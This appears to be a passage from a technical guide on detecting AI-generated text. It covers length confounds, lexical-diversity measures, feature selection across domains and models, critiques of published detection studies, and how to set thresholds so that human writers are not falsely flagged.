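A rare word can be much stronger evidence. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected in 2024, so the earlier trend accounts for only about one in 28 of the abstracts containing it. Even so, the word does not show who wrote a particular abstract. The author may have picked it up from other papers, or a model may have corrected the English of a human draft. The ratio also applies only to biomedical abstracts from that year, and would be lower in a field where people already used the word more often.

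Kobak and colleagues say that their method cannot identify individual abstracts. Using it that way would also distribute the errors unfairly, because someone who has always liked the word "delve" is likely to use it in paper after paper, and a detector based on the word would wrongly flag them repeatedly.

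## Text length and how to control for it

Text length causes two problems for a detector. If the human and machine texts in a collection differ in length, a classifier can learn to recognise length instead of authorship. Matching the lengths of the two classes solves this problem. The second problem is that a short text contains few words to measure, so its features are noisy even when the lengths match.

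### Length as a false clue

In *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026), students' short answers to a question about code averaged 92 characters, while language models' answers averaged 204 to 306. For longer written reflections, students averaged 440 characters and models 1,578 to 2,329. *C-ReD* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, reports that some models write more than people do and others write less. A classifier that learned from one generator to label long text as machine-written could therefore misclassify text from another.

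In *Robust detection of AI-generated text using stylometric-semantic modeling*, Tasnim and Khondoker (2026) trained a classifier on the public Human vs. LLM Text Corpus. It was 81% accurate on a balanced version of the data. Features describing the style of the whole document made up less than 1% of its inputs but dominated its decisions, and word count ranked first, with an importance score of 646. The classifier uses LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees and by default scores a feature by how often the trees split on it. This score does not measure how much accuracy would fall without the feature.

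Tasnim and Khondoker conclude that accurate detection needs such structural clues, but the ranking is better evidence that human and machine texts in the corpus differ in length. Balancing a dataset normally equalises the number of texts in each class, not their lengths. A builder can check for a length difference by training a classifier on word count alone. Deleting word count from the features only partly removes the length signal, because the number of sentences and the type-token ratio also depend on length.

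Length can help identify machine-generated text if people paste a chatbot's default output, but not if a teacher sets a word limit or a user asks for two sentences.

### How trimming leaves a clue of its own

Models don't always write to the requested length. In a 2026 test of three commercial detectors, the research group Epoch AI used passages of about 500 words, but GPT-5.5 wrote about 1.5 times the length requested. Epoch AI cut GPT-5.5's passages at the end of a sentence. Only those passages then stopped mid-thought, so it removed the last sentences of other passages too.

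This makes the endings more alike, but some difference probably remains. Cutting a 750-word passage to 500 words removes its last third, which may include the whole conclusion, while the other passages lose much less. Epoch AI was testing finished detectors, which could not learn from these passages, but a classifier trained on them could learn to treat a missing conclusion as a sign that GPT-5.5 wrote the passage.

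*Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trims the human and machine texts in each pair to the token count of the shorter one. If the human text has 310 tokens and the machine text has 260, the machine text keeps its natural ending and the human text probably stops mid-sentence. If the human texts are usually longer, a missing final full stop becomes a sign of human writing. Cutting both texts to 240 tokens would remove both endings.

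### Why the type-token ratio falls with length

Writers repeat more of their words as a text grows. A common approximation is that the number of different words grows as a power of the total number of words, *n*. With illustrative constants,

different words = 5 × n^0.6

type-token ratio = 5 × n^0.6 ÷ n = 5 ÷ n^0.4

| Words in the text | Different words | Type-token ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 79 | 0.79 |
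| 300 | 153 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 315 | 0.32 |

The ratio falls by more than half although the style has not changed. (With these constants the formula fails below about 56 words, where the ratio would exceed 1.)

Unlike the type-token ratio, word-frequency entropy rises with text length, because its maximum for a text of *n* words is log₂ *n*. The sentence about the baker in the previous section has a ratio of 0.69 and an entropy of 3.25 bits. Its first five words, "The baker opened the shop", have a higher ratio (0.80) but a lower entropy (1.92 bits).

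### Measures of vocabulary that correct for length

The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR), which Covington and McFall published in 2010, is the average type-token ratio over all windows of a fixed size in the text, with each window starting one word after the previous one. With a window of five words, the baker sentence has 12 windows. Nine contain five different words and three contain four, so MATTR is 57 ÷ 60 = 0.95.

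That is far above the ordinary ratio of 0.69 because "the baker" and "the shop" reappear at the end of the sentence, too far from their first appearance to fall in the same window. Bestgen points out in *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)* that the measure ignores such distant repetition. It also gives less weight to words near the beginning and end, which fall into fewer windows. Bestgen's smallest example is a five-word text with four identical words and a window of three. MATTR is 0.44 if the odd word comes first and 0.67 if it is in the middle. In a 150-word review with a window of 50, the first 49 and last 49 words count less than the words between them.

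In the *MATTR User Manual* (2007), Covington suggests a window of 100 words or fewer for detecting repetition, and a larger one, up to the length of the shortest text, for estimating the size of a writer's vocabulary.

MTLD, used in several of the studies of student essays and creative writing, measures how long a stretch of text stays diverse. The software reads from the start until the type-token ratio falls to a threshold (usually 0.72), counts one stretch, and begins again from the next word. Suppose a 350-word text has stretches of 90, 110 and 100 words, with 50 words left over, 43 of them distinct. The ratio for those 50 words is 0.86, halfway from 1 to 0.72, so they count as half a stretch. This pass gives a score of 350 ÷ 3.5 = 100. The software then repeats the calculation from the end of the text and averages the two scores.

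In its 2010 validation, MTLD was the only measure that did not vary with text length, but it can still be unstable in short texts. In a 50-word text, for example, using 45 different words instead of 43 can raise MTLD from 100 to 140.

Bestgen recommends a third measure, HD-D, for the diversity of a whole text. It is the average type-token ratio of all possible samples of a given size from the text, so it gives every word equal weight wherever it appears. For samples of five words from the baker sentence, HD-D is 0.88. Some studies found that HD-D depends on text length, but Bestgen attributes this finding mainly to a poor method of evaluation.

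### Whether length explains the vocabulary of machine text

Shan and colleagues found that machine text had a higher type-token ratio and higher entropy than human text, but they used versions of both measures that depend on length. Their human texts from Wikipedia and WikiHow are whole web pages. For the machine texts, they asked for roughly 200 to 300 words in their example prompts, and the software capped every output at 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words. They do not give the average length of the human or machine texts. They tried to balance the Wikipedia texts by length but sorted them by prompt length, which depends mainly on the length of the title for prompts like the one for "Nevadaplano".

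A difference in length alone would not raise both the type-token ratio and the entropy of the machine texts. Being shorter would raise their type-token ratio but lower their entropy, and being longer would do the reverse. This argument is an inference from Shan and colleagues' formulas, and they do not make it themselves. It is weaker for averages over several domains if the machine texts were shorter in some domains and longer in others.

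Their own checks help fill that gap. They divided the texts into four groups by word count and trained a separate classifier on each. Accuracy ranged from 90% to 95%, and the type-token ratio was the most useful feature in every group. Scrambling its values lowered accuracy by 22 to 45 percentage points. Entropy was more useful for shorter texts than for longer ones. Removing the longest tenth of the texts barely changed the overall accuracy.

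In another check, removing the counts of words and sentences lowered accuracy only from 91.7% to 91.0%. This check is less informative because the remaining features still carried information about length. The longest of the four groups has no upper limit, so the human web pages in it may be much longer than the machine texts. Length may therefore exaggerate the gap in type-token ratio, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

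### Why short texts give noisy scores

Average surprisal varies by chance, and it varies more in short texts. Suppose the surprisal of individual tokens has a standard deviation of 3 bits. If the tokens are independent, the standard error of the average (its typical distance from the average of a very long text of the same kind) is

standard error = 3 ÷ √(number of tokens)

Suppose the surprisal of each token varies independently with a standard deviation of 3 bits. The standard deviation of a text's mean surprisal is then 0.42 bits for 50 tokens and 0.13 bits for 500. If human text averages 0.5 bits per token more than machine text, a detector that uses this mean and has a false positive rate of 5% would catch about 32% of machine texts at 50 tokens and 98% at 500.

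Tokens in real text are not independent. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, correct for this with a ratio ρ, so that *n* tokens count as only ρ*n* independent ones. In their simulation, neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.3 and ρ is 0.54. Fifty tokens then count as 27, and the standard error in the example rises to 0.58 bits. They also derive the length a detector needs. When human and machine texts have the same spread per token, it is

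tokens needed = (1 ÷ ρ) × ((a + b) × spread ÷ gap)²

Here *a* depends on the false positive rate (1.64 for 5%) and *b* on the share of machine texts to catch (0.84 for 80%). The example needs about 220 tokens if the tokens are independent and about 410 if ρ is 0.54. Halving the gap between human and machine text quadruples the number of tokens needed.

Janga and Zhan then tested real detectors on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, using machine texts generated by Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They set a separate threshold for each text length, aiming for a 5% false positive rate. The table shows the share of machine texts the detectors caught.

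| Tokens | Log-likelihood | Binoculars |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 3.7% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 59.1% |

The standard deviation of human log-likelihood scores fell from 1.37 at 10 tokens to 0.42 at 200. The simple formula, which assumes independent tokens, predicts a fall to 0.31. One likely reason for the slower fall is that texts differ in subject and style, and reading more of one text does not average those differences away.

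The average score can change with length too. Human log-likelihood averaged −5.48 at 10 tokens and −3.46 at 200, probably because the first tokens have little context to make them predictable. A threshold set on 200-token texts therefore flagged only 1.0% of human texts at 10 tokens. For Binoculars, the average human score was the same at every length and only the spread changed, so a threshold set the same way flagged 29.4% of human texts at 10 tokens.

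Detectors can sometimes classify short texts well. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) trained separate neural detectors for each text length on scientific text. RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.874 with 25 characters (about four words) and 0.999 with 200 characters. Formulaic openings could explain some of the high score at 25 characters, but a formatting clue may also contribute. In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, every detector did worse as essay length fell from about 300 words to 50, although RoBERTa's performance dropped the least.

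### More text and more texts

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) studies how evidence accumulates over several samples from one source. Its result uses total variation, δ, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It is 0 if human and machine writing have identical distributions and 1 if no text could come from both. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) shows that when both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate for one text is (1 − δ) ÷ 2. At a δ of 0.1, the best possible detector is wrong 45% of the time.

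According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the number of samples needed to reach an AUROC of *A* grows in proportion to

(1 ÷ δ²) × log(1 ÷ (1 − A))

Halving δ quadruples the number of samples required, and raising the target from 0.90 to 0.99 doubles it. The theorem assumes independent samples, all from the same source, and the best possible detector. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that it also treats both distributions as known. Twenty posts from one account come closer to these conditions than twenty sentences from one essay, because the sentences share a topic and build on each other. A second theorem allows for dependence between samples and requires more of them.

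In one experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two. If the scores were normally distributed, a second independent passage would raise the AUROC to only about 0.81. They made the pairs from a limited set of passages, so the same passage may have appeared in both training and test pairs.

### Choosing a control

| Control | What it does | What remains |
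|---|---|---|
| Truncating every text to one length | Removes length as a clue and equalises the number of words measured | Discards evidence from long texts and may leave unnatural endings |
| Matching the lengths of the two classes | Removes length as a clue while keeping varied lengths | Short texts are still noisy |
| Windowing, or measuring pieces of equal size | Corrects features such as the type-token ratio and uses the whole text | Long documents still have steadier averages |
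| Reporting results by length band | Shows where the detector fails | Leaves any length clue in the training data |

Matching text lengths can reduce false positives on short human texts. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) trained a detector of Kazakh text on texts cut to lengths typical of machine output, with some much shorter excerpts from both classes. The share of 50-word human excerpts that it flagged fell from 26.9% to 13.2% at the default threshold. A separate threshold for that length reduced the rate to 1.3%. However, detection rates also fell for models that naturally write short texts, such as Sherkala, where the rate dropped from 69.3% to 61.3%.

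When documents are divided into windows, a grouped split has to keep each document's windows together. Each document also needs the same total weight, or a 5,000-word report will count 25 times as much as a 200-word review.

Length bands have to be narrow. When Janga and Zhan used one threshold for all texts from 10 to 100 tokens, again aiming to flag 5% of human texts, Binoculars flagged 10.6% of them at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100.

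The mix of domains can also change between length bands. News made up a third of Janga and Zhan's texts at most lengths but only 2.5% at 200 tokens, because few of the articles were that long. At that length, Binoculars detected 85% of machine reviews, 42% of machine news and 34% of machine encyclopedia text. Giving the three domains equal weight would lower its overall detection rate from 59% to about 54%, so part of the apparent gain from longer text came from the smaller share of news.

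## Selecting features that work on new domains and models

A feature that separates human from machine text in one collection may be useless in another, or even lead the detector to the wrong label. Builders therefore have to test how much each feature improves detection when added to the others, and whether it still helps on a domain or model absent from training.

### A procedure for choosing features

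The selection can follow six steps:

1. Keep one feature from each set that measures nearly the same thing.
2. Calculate the scaling, and the replacements for missing values, from the training texts only.
3. Rank the remaining features by how much they improve results on texts outside the training data, using a grouped split.
4. Remove whole groups of related features, one group at a time, and retrain after each removal.
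5. Repeat the comparison with an entire domain or model family left out of training.
6. Test the final choice once, on a domain and a model family that played no part in the selection.

Exact duplicates are common in feature software. ELFEN's *Feature Overview*, the documentation of a program that computes linguistic features, lists 25 measures of vocabulary. One divides the number of different words by √n, where *n* is the number of words in the text, and another divides it by √(2n). The first is always √2 times the second, so using both gives a classifier no extra information. A builder can find near-duplicates by checking which features rise and fall together in the training texts.

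Scaling replaces each value with its z-score, as in Burrows's Delta. If the training texts average 200 words with a standard deviation of 100, a 600-word essay gets a value of 4. If the builder recalculated the average from a test set of 600-word essays, the same essay would get 0, and its value would no longer show how far its length is from the training average. A detector that receives one essay at a time also has no test set to average over.

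### How importance rankings mislead

The simplest way to rank features is by the size of their coefficients, which are the weights a linear classifier such as logistic regression gives them. Coefficients are comparable only after the features are scaled. Without scaling, a word count in the hundreds tends to get a tiny coefficient and a pronoun rate in the hundredths a large one, however useful each feature is.

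Permutation importance works with any classifier. The builder shuffles one feature's values among the test texts and records how far accuracy falls.

SHAP values show how much each feature contributed to a single prediction. The calculation starts from the classifier's average output, adds the text's features one at a time, and records how much each changes the output. The change depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. A text's SHAP values add up to the difference between the classifier's output for that text and its average output. Averaging each feature's absolute values over many texts ranks the features by how much they affect the output.

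All three rankings can mislead when features are correlated. Suppose a classifier uses two unrelated features, average sentence length in words and the rate of commas, and labels 89% of texts correctly. Suppose the builder then adds average sentence length in characters, and that it is exactly proportional to the length in words.

| Measure | Length in words | Length in characters | Commas |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
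| Coefficient with two features | 2.0 | – | 1.5 |
| Coefficient with three features | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy lost by shuffling, two features | 27 points | – | 13 points |
| Accuracy lost by shuffling, three features | 7 points | 7 points | 13 points |
| Accuracy lost by removal and retraining, three features | 0 | 0 | 5 points |

Sentence length is more informative than commas, and it ranks first when the classifier has only those two features. When a second version of sentence length is added, training splits the weight between the two versions, and commas rank first by both coefficient size and shuffling. SHAP values change in the same way. For a linear classifier, the usual SHAP value is the coefficient times the text's distance from the average, so a text one unit above average on every feature gets 1.0 for each version of sentence length and 1.5 for commas.

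Removing one of the two versions of sentence length doesn't lower the detector's score, because the retrained detector uses the other. Removing both lowers the score by 12 points, more than twice the drop from removing the comma feature. Step 4 therefore removes related features as a group.

Correlation between features may also explain why the type-token ratio contributed nothing in Shan and colleagues' test on GPT-OSS 120B, while burstiness of word counts ranked first. They shuffled each feature's training values and retrained the detector, which has much the same effect as removing the feature. Without the type-token ratio, the retrained detector may have gotten the same information from burstiness.

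Even an accurate ranking of features shows only which ones the classifier uses. SHAP correctly identified paragraph count as important to one of Pudasaini and colleagues' classifiers, but paragraph count in that case was an artefact of formatting.

### 284 features on unfamiliar models and domains

El Attar and colleagues published the broadest test of this kind in June 2026. They used ELFEN to compute 284 features in 11 groups, which range from parts of speech to ratings of how emotional or concrete a text's words are. They used the updated version of the benchmark from *MAGE* (2023), which covers ten domains and 30 models from seven families. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which weights and adds features much as logistic regression does.

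El Attar and colleagues compared classifiers trained on the same kind of text as the test set with classifiers whose training data excluded the test set's model family, its domain, or both. The table gives averages over all the families, domains, or family-domain pairs.

| New in the test | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, new | Macro F1, familiar | Macro F1, new |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model family | 0.985 | 0.957 | 0.741 | 0.624 |
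| Domain | 0.986 | 0.964 | 0.903 | 0.800 |
| Both | 0.988 | 0.951 | 0.845 | 0.602 |

New model families look much harder than new domains when measured by macro F1, but AUROC is nearly equal for the two and drops only slightly in both cases. Most of the difference in macro F1 therefore comes from the classifier's decision threshold and the proportions of human and machine text in each test.

The results also vary widely between families. For each family in this table, the "familiar" classifier trained on that family alone, and the "new" classifier trained on the other six.

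| Family (number of models) | Macro F1, familiar | Macro F1, new |
|---|---:|---:|
| OPT (9) | 0.913 | 0.715 |
| EleutherAI (2) | 0.881 | 0.527 |
| Llama (6) | 0.786 | 0.692 |
| FLAN-T5 (5) | 0.766 | 0.670 |
| BigScience (3) | 0.656 | 0.594 |
| GLM (2) | 0.627 | 0.562 |
| OpenAI (3) | 0.555 | 0.610 |

Classifiers detected text from OpenAI's models better when trained on the other model families than when trained on OpenAI's own. El Attar and colleagues take this as evidence that many models share patterns. The OpenAI family here consists of GPT-3.5 and two older models, so the result is out of date for current assistants.

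Macro F1 fell most in the ROCStories domain, a set of short stories, from 0.931 to 0.698. The next largest drops were for HellaSwag, a set of short passages for testing commonsense reasoning, and then TLDR, a set of news items. The human texts in these three domains differ from those in most others mainly in length measures, such as token and syllable counts. For scientific abstracts, macro F1 rose slightly, from 0.913 to 0.925.

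A further test used four domains and two models, all absent from training. The classifier's macro F1 was 0.828 on GPT-4 and 0.780 on the much newer GPT-5.6. Scores varied so much by domain that an average over the four describes none of them well. On news from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, macro F1 was 0.979 for GPT-4 and 0.993 for GPT-5.6, but on dialogues it was only 0.488 and 0.443.

El Attar and colleagues then removed each group of features and retrained. The table gives the average change in macro F1, in percentage points, for the groups with the largest effects.

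| Group removed (number of features) | New families | New domains | New domains and models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lexical richness (3) | −10.6 | −15.5 | −23.6 |
| Entropy and compressibility (2) | −1.8 | −1.9 | +1.7 |
| Parts of speech (18) | −1.6 | −1.9 | −1.2 |
| Word forms, such as tense and number (58) | −0.3 | +0.1 | +2.9 |
| Psycholinguistic ratings (77) | −0.3 | +0.3 | +2.3 |

Lexical richness has the largest effect in every column. The part-of-speech features have a much smaller but consistent effect. Removing them lowered the score for all seven new families and nine of the ten new domains. One of the 18, the number of different parts of speech divided by the number of tokens, depends heavily on text length, so length may explain some of that consistency.

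The feature groups vary greatly in size, but the larger ones were not consistently more useful. The 77 psycholinguistic features hardly mattered for new model families or new domains, and in the final column the classifier did better without them.

### Why good rankings gave poor labels

When both the domain and the model family were new, the average AUROC was 0.951, but the average macro F1 was only 0.602. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while macro F1 also depends on the cut-off, which the classifier had learned from other domains and models. If a new domain raises all scores, their order stays the same, but many human texts cross the cut-off and are misclassified.

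Baidya and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a neural network similar to RoBERTa, on answers by people and ChatGPT, then tested it on equal numbers of answers by people and Mistral 7B. The network ranked the answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.876, but its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was 57.3% because it classified most of the human answers as machine text. Human answers scored 0.85 on average, and machine answers almost exactly 1.

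In El Attar and colleagues' test of new pairs, accuracy was lower because human texts far outnumbered machine texts. Each domain has about 2,900 human test texts, but the average family has only about 440 machine texts per domain, or 13% of the total. Average accuracy was 68.9%, while the average of the two classes' recall was 80.8%. These figures imply that the classifiers labelled roughly 97% of machine texts correctly, but only about 65% of human texts.

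With those error rates, 1,000 test texts would give roughly these counts:

| | Labelled human | Labelled machine |
|---|---:|---:|
| 866 human texts | 559 | 307 |
| 134 machine texts | 4 | 130 |

Only 130 of the 437 texts labelled as machine text are labelled correctly, and macro F1 is about 0.62, close to the published average. With 500 texts of each kind and the same error rates, macro F1 would be about 0.80. The estimate is rough because the share of machine texts varies between pairs, but it implies a false positive rate of about 35%, which neither the AUROC nor the macro F1 shows.

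The neural detector in the original *MAGE* study had the same weakness. On new domains its AUROC was 0.93 and it caught 98.75% of machine texts, but correctly identified only 38% of human texts. *MAGE* reports that adding 0.1% of the data from the new domain corrected much of the problem.

A shifted cut-off can also distort comparisons between detectors. In the test with four new domains and two new models, El Attar and colleagues' classifier had a macro F1 of 0.811, compared with 0.703 for Longformer, a neural detector. Longformer ranked the texts slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.892 compared with 0.883, but its learned cut-off suited them less well.

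### Testing the three-feature result

In the same test, El Attar and colleagues removed ten of the 11 feature groups, leaving only three lexical-richness features. These three scored 89.4%, against 81.1% for all 284 features. The researchers conclude that several groups capture signals that do not carry over to new domains, whereas lexical richness is a robust signal.

The three features are the type-token ratio, lexical density and the number of rare words in the text, which ELFEN defines as words that occur only once in the entire corpus. El Attar and colleagues counted rare words separately for each data split, so whether a word counts as rare depends on the other texts in the split.

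The models all continued the same human texts, which affects which words count as rare. *MAGE* describes sampling 9,581 human texts and having its models write versions of each one. El Attar and colleagues list 150,858 human texts, so most of them apparently have no machine text based on them. If a sampled opening names a footballer called Kettlewell and 30 models continue it, each machine text includes the opening, so "Kettlewell" occurs in at least 30 texts and never counts as rare. A name in a human text that no model continued may occur nowhere else in the split, and it would then count as rare.

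Machine texts could therefore have fewer rare words by this measure even if models and people used rare words equally often. The feature would then reflect how the researchers assembled the data. This explanation is an inference from the feature's definition and the dataset's make-up, and El Attar and colleagues neither propose nor test it.

The inference is stronger for the main dataset than for the 89.4%. According to *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025), *MAGE*'s test set for new domains has 762 human texts and 800 machine texts, all by GPT-4. El Attar and colleagues added texts by GPT-5.6 based on the same human texts, so there are about two machine texts for every human one. A word that both models chose and the person did not would still be left out of the count for machine texts. But a name that all three texts share would be left out for all of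 them, so the bias should be much smaller than with 30 continuations.

There are also other reasons to be cautious about the 89.4%. On the familiar mixture of domains and models, the same three features scored only 78.0%, against 83.2% for all 284. Unfamiliar text should normally be harder to classify, so the new test set may happen to suit these features. It contains only four domains, and the classifier's results varied enormously between them.

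The benefit of dropping the other groups also appears mainly in this one test. When El Attar and colleagues left out one model family at a time, removing any single group never raised macro F1 by more than 0.1 points. A builder who followed the procedure using only the training data would have had little reason to drop the other 281 features. El Attar and colleagues also seem to have used results on the same test texts to choose the order in which they removed groups. This makes the gain from dropping the first few groups look larger than it would on fresh data, although lexical richness would have been the last group left in either order.

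Text length could also contribute. El Attar and colleagues kept only the plain type-token ratio from ELFEN's many vocabulary measures, treating the others as equivalent, but this ratio falls as texts get longer. For BBC news, where removing lexical richness hurt detection the most, they print two human articles of 978 and 1,191 tokens beside machine versions of 160 and 190. The human type-token ratios are 0.28 and 0.29, and the machine ones are 0.68 and 0.56. The difference in length alone would produce much of that gap. They chose these examples to illustrate a strong effect, so other pairs may be closer in length.

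Several checks could separate these explanations:

- Keep one machine text per human text, and drop human texts that have no machine partner. Both classes then have the same number of texts on each subject.
- Count rare words against a fixed outside corpus, such as a large collection of older books and news. A word then has the same rarity whatever else is in the split.
- Cut the texts to equal lengths, or replace the type-token ratio with its moving average, which ELFEN also computes.
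- Leave out the rare-word count and see how well the other two features do alone.

If the three features still score near 89% after the first three changes, they measure a real difference in vocabulary. A sharp fall after the first two would mean the count depended on how the dataset was built.

A detector in use would need the outside corpus anyway. If a teacher submits only one essay, that essay is the whole corpus, and every word it uses once counts as unique. If the teacher submits it with 29 others on the same novel, the names of the novel's characters no longer count as rare, so the same essay gets a different score.

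### Features that fail outside their benchmark

Pudasaini and colleagues' results also cast doubt on lexical richness as a general sign of machine text. They give average type-token ratios for three datasets:

| Dataset | Human texts | Machine texts |
|---|---:|---:|
| PAN CLEF | 0.555 | 0.590 |
| COLING | 0.626 | 0.608 |
| Ghostbuster | 0.494 | 0.494 |

The ratio was higher for machine text in PAN CLEF, higher for human text in COLING, and equal in Ghostbuster, a set of essays, news and creative writing. The share of a text's distinct words that appear only once followed the same pattern. A classifier can use a feature whose direction changes between collections only if it has information about which kind of collection a new text resembles.

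Their selection method could not have caught this. For each of the two training datasets, they trained a classifier, dropped the least important of the 38 features, and repeated. They kept the set of 30 features that did best in cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of a dataset after training on the other four. The test texts came from the same benchmark as the training texts, so the procedure favored any clue found throughout that benchmark, including the number of paragraphs.

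The table shows F1 for machine text when the classifiers were applied to the other dataset. The last row shows the result for a rule that labels every text as machine text.

| Classifier | PAN CLEF to PAN CLEF | PAN CLEF to COLING | COLING to COLING | COLING to PAN CLEF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Support vector machine | 0.973 | 0.766 | 0.768 | 0.781 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.969 | 0.672 | 0.785 | 0.786 |
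| Random forest (decision trees) | 0.958 | 0.749 | 0.803 | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression | 0.955 | 0.765 | 0.755 | 0.828 |
| Everything is machine text | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

None of the classifiers trained on PAN CLEF beat the trivial rule on COLING. Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that linear models are more stable than decision trees, but a linear model that flagged nearly every text would also score about 0.77, so F1 for one class is not enough to show that linear models are stable.

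The failure may also be partly due to a software inconsistency. The feature that mattered most to the classifier trained on PAN CLEF was the variety of parts of speech, defined as the entropy of their distribution. Its average is between 2.2 and 2.3 in PAN CLEF and about 12 in COLING. An entropy of 12 bits would require about 4,000 different parts of speech, but software for English uses about 50 at most. The COLING figure looks more like a count of the different parts of speech in a text. If the classifiers received these values, the most important feature measured different things in training and testing, and some of the fall in F1 came from this inconsistency. Recomputing the feature for both datasets with the same program would settle the question.

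Tests on newer models are also hard to interpret. Pudasaini and colleagues write that their best COLING classifier missed nearly 60% of texts by GPT-5.2, but their table gives 3.4%. Even the lower figure would be weak evidence that the classifier works on GPT-5.2, because the test contained only machine texts. The same classifier had wrongly flagged 74% of human texts in their error analysis, and a detector that flags most texts will miss few machine texts from any model.

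Baidya and colleagues' results show that a larger set of features can transfer better or worse, depending on the classifier. When they trained on the ChatGPT dataset and tested on the Mistral one, going from 22 features to more than 60 raised the AUROC of a random forest from 0.783 to 0.856 but lowered that of logistic regression from 0.741 to 0.673. The random forest with more features also had more and deeper trees, which may account for some of its gain.

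XGBoost with the larger feature set had an AUROC above 0.99 on familiar data. The AUROC fell to 0.863 when Baidya and colleagues trained on ChatGPT answers and tested on Mistral answers, and to 0.904 in the other direction. They describe this as a change of both domain and model, but about 69% of the question-and-answer pairs in the ChatGPT dataset came from the same Reddit forum as the Mistral dataset, so the change of model may matter more. El Attar and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by leaving out a domain and a model family in separate tests.

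### Adding features to a neural detector

Computed features can also supplement a neural detector. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* adds 30 features, chosen from 62, to two networks, BERT and DeBERTa. It chose the features using only training texts from HC3 Plus, so the later test sets could not influence the choice. It ranked them by the average of their correlation with the label and their mutual information with it, which measures how much knowing a feature's value reduces uncertainty about the label.

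Both scores are calculated for each feature separately, so near-duplicates tend to get similar scores. The 62 features include six readability formulas, several of which combine sentence length with word length. If one scores well, the others are likely to take up places in the top 30 too.

In the combined detector, BERT turns the text into 768 numbers. A second, smaller network gives each of the 30 features a weight that can differ from text to text, then turns the weighted features into 128 numbers. A final classifier receives all 896 numbers.

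The paper keeps the threshold chosen on HC3 Plus and tests the detectors on M4, a benchmark with five English domains and older generators such as ChatGPT and BLOOMZ. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on human texts and its accuracy on machine texts.

| Domain | BERT | BERT with features | DeBERTa with features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wikipedia | 87.4% | 90.0% | 74.5% |
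| WikiHow | 80.7% | 81.3% | 79.5% |
| Reddit | 85.8% | 86.4% | 90.2% |
| Scientific abstracts | 69.4% | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Peer reviews | 74.9% | 76.3% | 93.0% |
| Average | 79.6% | 81.9% | 82.4% |

The features raised BERT's scores in all five domains, by 2.3 points on average and most of all on scientific abstracts. Across five training runs of an improved version of DeBERTa, the average score had a standard deviation of 1.0 point. If BERT's scores vary as much, this gain between two single runs is encouraging but could still be partly due to chance.

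The paper gives no M4 score for DeBERTa without the features, so we can't tell how much they helped it. Changing the network had far larger effects within domains than adding features did. With features, DeBERTa scored 17 points higher than BERT on peer reviews and 15 points lower on Wikipedia. These two versions also made different kinds of error. BERT recognised 93% of human texts but caught only 13% of Llama's, while DeBERTa recognised only 69% of human texts but caught 95% of Llama's.

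The paper also removed one category of features at a time. Removing readability lowered balanced accuracy by 1.65 points, and removing vocabulary lowered it by 1.52. With readability as the only category, the detector scored 83.15%, the same as the average of the five repeated runs with all 30 features. So most of the 30 features seem to add little once the network has the text and a few readability scores.

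These rankings differ sharply from those of El Attar and colleagues, who found that removing readability features made almost no difference, while removing lexical richness features lowered performance by up to 28 points. A neural network already has access to the words, so it may have learned much of the information a vocabulary feature would provide, whereas El Attar and colleagues' classifier had only the computed features. A feature's contribution to one detector is therefore a poor guide to its contribution to another.

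Features did not solve the problem of new models either. The improved DeBERTa version caught 99.6% of 23,463 answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash to questions from HC3 Plus, but 82.7% of 1,000 answers by Gemini 3.0 Pro in a harder test. To find out whether the features reduce such losses, a builder would have to run each network several times with and without them and compare the results on the same new models and human texts.

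## Setting the threshold and measuring false accusations

Each human text that scores above a detector's threshold is a potential false accusation. Builders therefore usually decide what share of human texts they are willing to flag, then find the threshold that flags that share.

### Choosing a threshold from human texts

The builder needs only human texts to set the threshold, but the detector must not have trained on them, because it has usually learned to give low scores to the human texts in its training data. The builder divides these held-out texts into a calibration set and a test set.

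Suppose the calibration set has 2,000 human-written essays and the target false positive rate is 1%, which allows 20 flags. The builder scores the essays and sorts them from most to least machine-like. If the 20th essay scores 0.83 and the 21st scores 0.81, a threshold of 0.82 flags exactly 20. The builder keeps that threshold and measures the false positive rate again on the test set. Finally, the builder runs the detector on machine texts to measure how many it catches at the same threshold.

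The second measurement matters because only about 20 essays determined the threshold. A different sample of 2,000 essays would have given a different threshold, and the true rate of false accusations at 0.82 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.5%.

The calibration texts also have to resemble the texts the detector will receive. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* set the threshold of an open version of Pangram to flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark. On web pages from before 2022, the same threshold flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The false positives clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates caused them.

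Some scores are easy to mistake for probabilities. According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, Pangram 4's "assistance score" is the probability that a text is AI-generated plus half the probability that it is AI-assisted. A text that is certainly AI-assisted scores 0.5, as does a text that is equally likely to be fully human or fully AI-generated. Flagging only texts that score above 0.95 therefore doesn't limit false positives to 5%.

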